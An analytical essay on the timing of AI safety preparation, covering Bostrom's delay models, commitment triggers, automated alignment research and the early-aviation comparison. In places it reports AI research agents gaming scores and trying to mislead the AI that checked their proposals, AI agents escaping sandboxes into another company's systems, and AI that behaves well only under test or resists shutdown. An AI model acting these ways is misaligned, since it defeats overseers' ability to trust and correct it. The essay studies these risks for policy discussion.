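He gives no probabilities, so the list doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also admits that calling for a pause might help, for example by making politicians more willing to fund safety research as a compromise. Of the pauses he considers, he finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the leading company is currently no more than a few months ahead.

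### What a delay would cost

Even a well-designed pause postpones whatever good AI would do. In his paper, Bostrom tries to measure the harm of such a delay for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to a risky operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because people who don't play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

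His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when

*(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40*

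which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Few people who worry about AI want to do without it forever, so the more useful model lets safety research reduce the risk every year. People who wait get a safer launch, but some of them die first. Bostrom derives the best length of wait:

*wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

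Here p₀ is the risk if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). A negative result means it is best to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula shows that waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). The second column below is calculated from this expression, and the waits come from the paper.

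| Yearly fall in the risk | Waiting stops being worthwhile at a risk of | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year of research would reduce it by about two percentage points. But during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch, so waiting gains nothing. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress, because waiting has little benefit if research makes almost no progress.

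Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research always advances at the same speed. He expects very fast progress in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to stay fairly fast for about another year and then slow. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before its full release.

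This supports Hanson's view that people learn most when they have the actual system in front of them. But it requires that somebody can stop at that point, and Bostrom recognises that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The tests in his model are weak. A system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

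### How far to trust the surgery comparison

The assumed death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people alive today will die several decades from now. If the death rate in his formula is 0.8%, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then roughly a decade instead of eight months.

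The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much people value very long lives. If they value each later year 3% less than the one before, that risk drops from 97% to about 44% in the choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom includes this discounting in his later models. He also includes the possibility that life after a successful launch would be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch. He says a medical breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

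A bigger assumption is that only people alive today count. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, shows that he already thought this view favoured speed. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future would count only extinction as a harm of waiting, not deaths from old age. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AI with the danger from other catastrophes while people wait, and finds that launching could still be rational at a risk of a few per cent.

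The two views can lead to very different waits. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. Someone who wants to give humanity the best chance of surviving should wait until the risk from AI is about 0.9%. If that risk is 50% today, the wait is about 38 years, while Bostrom's formula gives 9.4 years.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that an earlier generation using the same reasoning would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and might have ended the human race. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this view is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible ethical view, and that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. He is probably right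 about the spending, but the model assumes indifference to whether there are any future generations, and a government that neglects them can still care whether they exist.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts years and quality of life and leaves out what people want. Häggström thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as advice to hurry, even though Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy.

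The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if it goes wrong, only the patient dies. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would decide for everyone, including healthy young people, who have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date than people who are healthy and comfortable, but his formula can't be used to determine whose interests the date should be based on.

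His argument against delaying AI for long is not a reason to postpone safety research. If early research reduced the initial risk from 50% to 25%, and later research continued to reduce it by 10% a year, the best wait in his model would fall from 9.4 years to 2.8.

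## Which preparations to make now and which to leave

Early research shortens the wait only if it addresses the danger people eventually face, and it can easily address the wrong one. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked when each kind of work is most valuable. He was writing for people who expected to spend decades reducing the risk of human extinction and had to decide what to do first.

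One reason to leave work until later is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI wasn't the most serious danger, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord would blame her for depending so much on luck, though not for failing to predict this.

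Four other effects favour starting early, including course setting and self-improvement. Course setting means finding out whether people are doing the right work and moving them if they aren't. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs people who can switch between dangers, it gains more by noticing this in the first year than in the tenth. Self-improvement covers any lasting gain that is easy to maintain, such as a university degree, which is worth more at the start of a career than near the end.

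Growth means using work now to get more work later. Saving money is one way, but recruiting can be faster. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting early could bring in a hundred hours of other people's work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Serial depth applies to work done in stages, such as building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next can start. If safety research has many such stages, hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

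He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He had no data for either figure, but if he was measuring both against later research, they imply that an hour of early recruiting could be worth more than a hundred hours of early research.

A movement that grows by 10% a year takes about 24 years to become ten times larger. If it started in 2014, it would reach that size in 2038, which is now Ord's median date for transformative AI. If it starts growing at that rate in 2026, it will only have tripled by then. In his 2014 essay, Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Half the time between that essay and his median date has passed,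 so by his own reasoning more people should now be doing the specialist work.

Ord allows for some specific research even at the start. People may need it to find out whether a danger is real, to win enough academic respect to attract other researchers, or to hold together a movement that would otherwise discuss only abstractions. He counts all these benefits as course setting or growth. This makes his distinction harder to apply than it looks, because a paper that is useless as a safeguard may still persuade a good mathematician to join the field.

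### Work that takes years to pay off

In his 2026 essay, Ord lists nine activities that can be very valuable, but only after some years: founding a research field, starting an organisation or company, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through a large organisation or government, and training students in AI safety or governance. Over the next three years, most of these would achieve less than quicker activities would.

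Ord's examples are encouraging, but they are successes he chose, and he doesn't say how many new fields and organisations failed. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

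Ord's median date for AI's arrival is about twelve years away, so a ten-year project that starts now has a slightly better than even chance of finishing in time. It is therefore still the better choice if it would achieve at least twice as much as a quick one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

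### What to leave to more capable AI

Researchers who wait may have better information and AI to do much of the work. Some people conclude that only alignment needs attention now. They argue that a misaligned superintelligent AI will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this conclusion in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, searching for them by hand now helps only until that AI arrives. They would mostly leave nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to learn about it.

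Other problems may arrive before AI can help with them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI wouldn't restore the balance of power afterwards, because the same group would control it.

Some chances to act also disappear with time. A treaty can take years to negotiate. Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already have their jobs. Early rules can last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new space agreements by about 2027.

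Their most interesting example is an agreement to share power, which has to be signed while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. If the value of power grows with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. A country that has already won has no reason to sign. It would also have little reason to keep a promise it made earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult.

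Early work can also determine how useful AI advice will be. Civil servants who handle sensitive matters often can't use the best publicly available AI models, and changing the purchasing and security rules takes time. Officials could train with these tools now to learn when to trust them.

A simple way to apply this reasoning is to ask whether a million extra researchers would get the job done faster. They would speed up a search for drugs, but they wouldn't make a parliament meet more often or give a minister ten years' experience. We can use this test to decide when a job has to begin, but not to tell whether anyone knows enough to do it well. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work on legal rights for digital beings, but those beings may be very different from anything people imagine today. They acknowledge that somebody in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's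 main problems, even by trying hard.

They also propose making faster progress on AI algorithms now, so that the intelligence explosion starts sooner but is less abrupt. This conflicts with their other suggestions because it would leave less time for treaties and training.

### Automated safety researchers

Even alignment research might be something to leave to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic with the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

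For each behaviour, AI agents first reviewed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it to a small AI model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The five could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score combined three to five public tests and was zero unless the method improved the model's results on every test. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one safety test from the agents.

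In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On the secret test, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs $960, excluding chips, while one person working for eight hours at the study's rate costs $1,200.

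The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The humans couldn't test their ideas and try again, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

In a further trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that an AI could align a much more capable successor, because the two models had similar overall ability and the score came from the type of test on which Sonnet had been trying to raise scores.

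Chen and colleagues recognise that their tests are only a substitute for observing behaviour in real use, and that further training on other tasks might undo the improvements. Some dangerous behaviours have no test because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each experiment slow. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI that checked its proposals.

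All of this depended on good tests that people had already made. When the agents tried to raise their scores on a single test instead of several, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. So the agents took over the work of finding a remedy for a fault that people had already defined and learned to measure.

### Help that is wrong or too late

AIs that do research could mislead people without meaning to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. If people keep only the AI research they approve of, the remaining mistakes will be the ones they are worst at noticing.

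One such task is combining many results into a single judgement. Suppose ten safety tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2% chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes all ten useless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 2%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common in AI-generated research than in human research, because copies of the same model would do much of the AI-generated work.

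Scientists usually correct such errors by testing ideas against the world. Many physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. With a sufficiently capable AI, people might discover their error only after releasing it. This is a good reason not to rely on AI to decide whether its successor is safe, but a much weaker reason to avoid using it to search for remedies that people can check.

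AI's help with alignment could also come too late. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* examines whether AI can speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research. Researchers can test code by running it, but they can't safely find out whether a powerful AI would try to take over by giving it the chance. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* states that safety progress must therefore stay ahead of capability progress at every stage, or else hold it back.

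*Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, which resembles ordinary science, and less so about automating conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. It adds that automated experiments could help test and improve the AI that does the conceptual work. But people would need to work out how to check that AI's answers before relying on them. They can probably leave much of the search for remedies until they have better AI, but they have a stronger reason to develop tests and ways of checking AI research now.

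### Promises that wait for a trigger

People who can't agree on whether to restrict AI now may still agree on what would justify restricting it later. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky recommends promises of the form "if an AI can do this, we will take these precautions". Signing one doesn't require believing that the danger is close. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, from the same year, proposes six capabilities that might deserve such promises. *If-Then Commitments* notes that by mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar.

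This is close to the schedule that Yudkowsky demands from people who want to wait. If a restriction would cost $10 billion and there is a 30% chance of ever reaching the trigger, the expected cost is $3 billion. But most of the preparation can't wait for the trigger. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and an AI becomes dangerous six months after it reaches the trigger. Either someone starts work a year before the trigger, or the company has to keep its promise to stop, which protects people during the year it takes to catch up.

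Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous AI, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

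Anthropic's reason for this change was that if rivals are only months behind and don't stop, one company's pause delays the danger by only a few months. But the company already had strong rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If Bostrom is right that the leading company is at most a few months ahead, the new condition will rarely require a pause. This one case shows that a company can rewrite its own rule before the rule becomes hard to follow. Companies won't necessarily abandon every such promise, since some precautions are much easier for them to take.

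*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that governments make the promises instead. Each signatory would want to check that the others were complying. A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a company policy, but it would take much longer to agree on, so negotiations would have to start well before anyone reached the trigger.

Choosing the trigger is difficult too. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI pretends to be aligned. It argues that AI models have now met, or nearly met, the conditions in all of its examples, so companies should pause. But the triggers may have been poorly chosen, because a model that deceives people in a laboratory test may not be able to do much harm. The right triggers are hard to foresee, just as the right safeguards are. A promise therefore needs a measurable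 threshold and a revision process that the company can't use alone.

### Resilience as common ground

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They want governments to choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This approach is similar to robust decision making but doesn't use a computer model.

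Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage when it comes. They divide the measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press;
- building the ability to respond, such as technical expertise in government and research on AI risks;
- direct protections that help in any future, including early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers;
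- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different forecasts can support them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of progress in a decade, also want more technical experts in government, which is some evidence that such agreement is possible. People with different forecasts could also agree on protection against biological attacks because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, restricting access to dangerous materials works whether or not the attacker used AI.

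They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly severe. Also, if many products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

People who expect faster change have reason to doubt that resilience is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions that learn by trial and error will be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can safely learn from their mistakes with a misaligned superintelligence. Both arguments apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, though neither was written in reply to it. On this view, the shared measures are still worthwhile but address only part of the danger.

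Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course. But they acknowledge that nobody can control the spread of a model after its developer has released it openly. Open release therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand than a grant or a training programme, which a government can end.

The table gives rough judgements about five measures, from the longest lead time to the shortest.

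| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Reversibility | Dependence on the event's form | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people in AI safety and governance | 5–10 years | Moderate | High: people can change jobs | Low | Now |
| A law that requires precautions once AI reaches a trigger | Several years | Low before the trigger, perhaps very high after it | Moderate: lawmakers can amend it, but slowly | Moderate: the trigger has to measure the right thing | Draft it now; apply the restrictions at the trigger |
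| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Months to a few years | Low to moderate | High | Moderate: new kinds of AI need new tests | Now, with regular revision |
| A remedy for a known fault in one kind of model | Days to weeks if good tests exist | Low, and falling as AI does more of the work | High for the remedy, but the money is gone | High | When the model exists |
| Open release of a highly capable model | Days | Low for the developer, possibly very high for everyone else | None | High: it may help if AI is a normal technology and do great harm if it isn't | Only after testing that model |

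## The comparison with early aviation

Training specialists and writing tests before transformative AI exists makes sense only if people can do something useful about a technology's dangers before building it. Two leading figures at Facebook (now Meta) have argued that they can't, using aircraft as an example.

In a 2016 interview with Mathias Döpfner for the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said the debate about AI reminded him of someone in the 1800s worrying that people might one day have planes and that the planes might crash. He said people developed planes first and took care of safety afterwards, and that nobody would ever have built one if safety had come first. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he also said in the interview that he expected machines to keep serving humans "unless we really mess something up".

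Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the comparison several times in 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a press event in Paris that June, LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, he said, and they later became incredibly reliable. In October he told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented jets. The date comes from Today in the Markets, which reposted the interview. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* interpreted his remark as opposition to any real regulation. LeCun also called the debate about extinction very premature until somebody had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat.

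Flying is now so safe that the comparison is reassuring. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. As an argument for leaving AI safety until later, it has three premises:

1. Engineers made flying safe after they had invented it.
2. Nobody could have done anything useful about its safety before then.
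3. AI resembles flying in the ways that matter here.

Zuckerberg's version is stronger because he also thinks putting safety first would have prevented the invention. The Wright brothers, who built the first successful powered aeroplane, are an awkward example for him because they spent years working on control before they fitted an engine.

### What people could do before they could fly

George Cayley, an English baronet, published *On Aerial Navigation* in 1809 and 1810, more than 90 years before the Wrights' powered flights. Many earlier inventors had tried to use flapping wings for both lift and propulsion. Cayley treated these as separate problems, with a fixed surface to hold the machine up and a source of power to overcome air resistance. He also worked on stability. Wings set in a shallow V tend to help a machine that tips sideways roll back level, and a tail can stabilise and steer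 it. He had measured lift with a surface on a rotating arm and flown model gliders, but no engine of his time was light enough for a full-sized machine.

Cayley was close to the person Zuckerberg imagined, someone in the 1800s thinking about how flying machines might go wrong. Many airliners still have wings in the shallow V that he recommended for stability. But he could not have helped with ice on the wings or crowded airports, because those problems came with aircraft that nobody yet knew how to build.

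Diplomats also acted early. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature", which could cover bombers that did not yet exist. The ban was to last only five years, partly because the American delegate William Crozier argued that future aircraft might bomb accurately enough to shorten wars. France and Germany were among the powers that did not sign its renewal in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs by hand in Libya. The diplomats had foreseen the danger, but governments lost interest in the ban once aircraft looked useful in war.

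LeCun's date for the turbojet doesn't suit his comparison well, because someone had already designed one. Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet on 16 January 1930. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. His first engine ran in 1937, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939. Although Whittle had only a design in 1930, he could have explained then that a safe turbojet would need turbine blades that survived great heat and stress, and that better alloys would help. He could hardly have predicted how a passenger cabin would behave after a thousand flights at high altitude.

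Choosing 1925 makes the comparison only slightly more favourable to LeCun. A rule about jet cabins written that year would probably have been useless, but governments were already regulating airlines that flew propeller aircraft. An international convention of 1919 required certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences for flights between countries, Britain had employed an official inspector of air accidents since 1915, and American federal rules followed in 1926. When jets arrived, governments already had people who could certify an aircraft and investigate a crash. This general-purpose preparation did not depend on anyone foreseeing the jet engine.

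According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Draws Startling Parallel Between AI And Airplane Crashes*, LeCun asked why AI engineers should be more frightened of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Elon Musk replied in 2023 that planes crashed frequently until the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop companies cutting corners. LeCun answered that this took 50 years, and that nobody even had a blueprint for human-level AI. The FAA does date from 1958, but by then Americans had been licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft for three decades. Higgins mentions an earlier federal authority, created by Congress in 1938, that included an Air Safety Board.

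People did useful work on the safety of flying before anyone could fly, and on the safety of jets before any had been built, but they couldn't write the detailed rules. That is a reason to put off specific preparation. Zuckerberg and LeCun, however, need a reason to put off nearly all preparation.

### Kites, wind tunnels and crashes

In *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes how the Wright brothers handled the danger of flying. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, had made many successful flights before he lost control in 1896, fell and broke his neck. The news led the Wrights to take up the problem of flight. They decided to solve control before power because, as Wilbur wrote, a machine under proper control would descend slowly and land safely if its engine failed.

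The Wright brothers often flew their glider as a kite from the ground. When they went up in it, they flew low over soft sand. They found the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. They learned to twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which let the pilot correct a roll. They added a motor only after this work. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power first, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac River.

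Crawford concludes that the Wrights could not have solved the control problem without building and testing a plane, because no theory was good enough to guide them. He agrees with LeCun that commercial flying became safe only through decades of small improvements.

But "trial and error" covers two different ways of learning. Critics of Crawford's conclusion reply that the Wrights had to get most of their information without testing an aeroplane, because testing one they couldn't control might have killed them. The Wrights had no reliable theory either. They learned from birds, kites, the wind tunnel and tests of separate parts, and made comparatively few flights in which a mistake could be fatal. The table shows what was lost in learning several important lessons in aviation.

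| Lesson | How people learned it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wing can provide lift, and its shape can keep a machine steady (Cayley, by 1810) | Rotating arm and model gliders | 0 |
| A pilot needs better control than shifting his weight can give (1896) | Lilienthal's last glide | 1 |
| Twisting the wings and moving the tail can control a machine (the Wrights, 1899–1902) | Kites, wind tunnel and gliders | 0 |
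| A broken propeller can disable the controls (1908) | A demonstration flight | 1 |
| A jet's cabin can crack much sooner than tests suggest (1954) | Two airliner crashes, then tests in a water tank | 56 |

The man killed in 1908 was Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer flying as Orville Wright's passenger. A propeller blade split and struck a wire that braced the rudder, and the plane dived into the ground. The Wrights could not have found this fault by testing kites and gliders, which have no propellers. They might have found it by running the propellers for longer on the ground.

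The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a better example for LeCun. In January 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators thought fire was the most likely cause, so engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

British researchers then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because the metal had cracked at the corner of an opening. Engineers had known for a century, from studying railway axles, that repeated loads crack metal. De Havilland had tested for this, and its test section had survived more than 15,000 simulated flights. But the company had earlier subjected the same section to an unusually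 high pressure, which happened to make the metal around the openings more resistant to cracks than in a normal aircraft.

The Comet supports both sides. Theory and testing missed a fatal flaw that only real flights exposed, as LeCun would expect. But the researchers found the cause by testing in a tank, where nobody could get hurt, and a better test of the same kind could have found it before the plane carried passengers.

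AI researchers can also look for safer ways to test their ideas, as the Wrights did with kites and wind tunnels. Anthropic's automated researchers tried their remedies on small models first. But a small model may lack an ability that makes a large one dangerous, such as detecting when people are testing it. Crawford doesn't claim that the Wrights' approach would transfer directly to AI. He points out that the Wrights were lucky because the danger of falling was obvious. Early X-ray technicians didn't see the danger in calibrating their machines with their bare hands, and many later had to have those hands amputated.

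### A crash that kills everyone

By Higgins's count, about 185,000 people have died in more than 89,000 civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began, an average of about two deaths per accident. Each crash was a tragedy for the people involved, but others could investigate it and change the next aircraft. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun described the decades of fine-tuning that made airliners safe, and the editor added in a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

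Some people fear an AI failure that could leave nobody to investigate it. Suppose a technology has 89,000 accidents before it becomes safe, and each has a one in a million chance of ending human civilisation. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 8.5%. At one in 100,000 per accident, the chance rises to about 59%. People can therefore rely on learning from accidents only if even the worst ones stay limited, which nobody had reason to doubt for aeroplanes.

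LeCun told TIME that the scenario critics imagine was like building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without any tests and hoping it wouldn't blow up. He thinks no engineer would do that, and that AI companies would test a powerful system just as aircraft companies test a jet.

Like Hanson, others expect smaller failures to come first. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicts that annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, will appear long before very intelligent and hostile ones. Schneier, a security expert, therefore expects to see new security risks well before they arrive.

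This answer is reasonable if the small failures resemble the large one and people interpret them correctly. The engineers who modified the Comet after the first crash were skilled and strongly motivated, and they had a wrecked aircraft, but they still changed the wrong things. They found the cause because a second aircraft crashed and they could then test a third cabin until it broke.

Schneier also thinks AI and robots are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same type. This danger has no close counterpart in aviation. The early Comets all shared a weakness, but they had flown different numbers of flights, so they did not all break up at once and the airlines had time to ground the rest. If a million copies of an AI model share a flaw, the same message or software update could trigger it in all of them within hours.

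### A wing cannot tell that it is in a wind tunnel

Engineers can trust a wind tunnel because a wing has no goals that could make it behave differently during a test. An AI that pursues a goal might, as Alexander warned, behave well only while people can stop it. A comparable aeroplane would fly perfectly until every airline had bought one and then crash, and aircraft engineers have never had to design tests for such a machine.

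Even a machine with no goals can be hard to stop. When Frank Whittle first ran his jet engine in 1937, it kept accelerating after he closed the fuel valve, because leaked fuel had collected inside it, and it stopped only when that fuel had burned off. The fault was simple to find because a machine with no goals does not try to conceal its faults.

One of LeCun's answers is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told TIME that orangutans are clever but do not want to dominate anyone, because they are not a social species. He also said that people who expect AI to want to dominate are projecting human nature onto machines. In Taylor's report, he adds that AI will still run in a data centre with an off switch.

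The danger people describe doesn't depend on a desire to dominate, however. An AI that wants only to finish a task would still have a reason to avoid being switched off if it understood that this would leave the task unfinished. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems will act on such reasons. Some defenders of the aviation comparison argue that AI systems mostly haven't, and that critics who expected machines to seek power whatever their goals should take this as evidence against their theory.

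In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried about this or similar incidents. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that OpenAI had very badly designed its sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems meant to contain the agents.

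He may well be right about the cause, but the incident still weakens the comparison, because the agents found the gaps in their containment themselves, which an aeroplane cannot do. Containing such a system is closer to computer security than to building wings.

LeCun's most constructive answer, which he gave to TIME, is that people could hard-wire objectives into an AI so that it cannot produce any output that breaks its guardrails. He compared choosing those guardrails to writing laws for people, and said he had thought about the problem for years. The proposal seems inconsistent with his remark about 1930, because it is a safety feature for a machine that he says nobody has invented.

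### The airships that nobody mentions

LeCun often adds other technologies to the list. In a public debate in 2023, he mentioned old fears about writing, printing and trains. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called people who want to block AI "medieval" and compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire when they resisted the printing press. He implies that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably exaggerating those of AI.

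The objection is that such lists contain only technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe. Suppose people raise the alarm about 100 inventions, and 20 prove so dangerous that everyone gives them up. A century later the other 80 are part of daily life, and the alarms about them look foolish. Someone who looks only at those 80 will conclude that alarms are always wrong, though one in five was right. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

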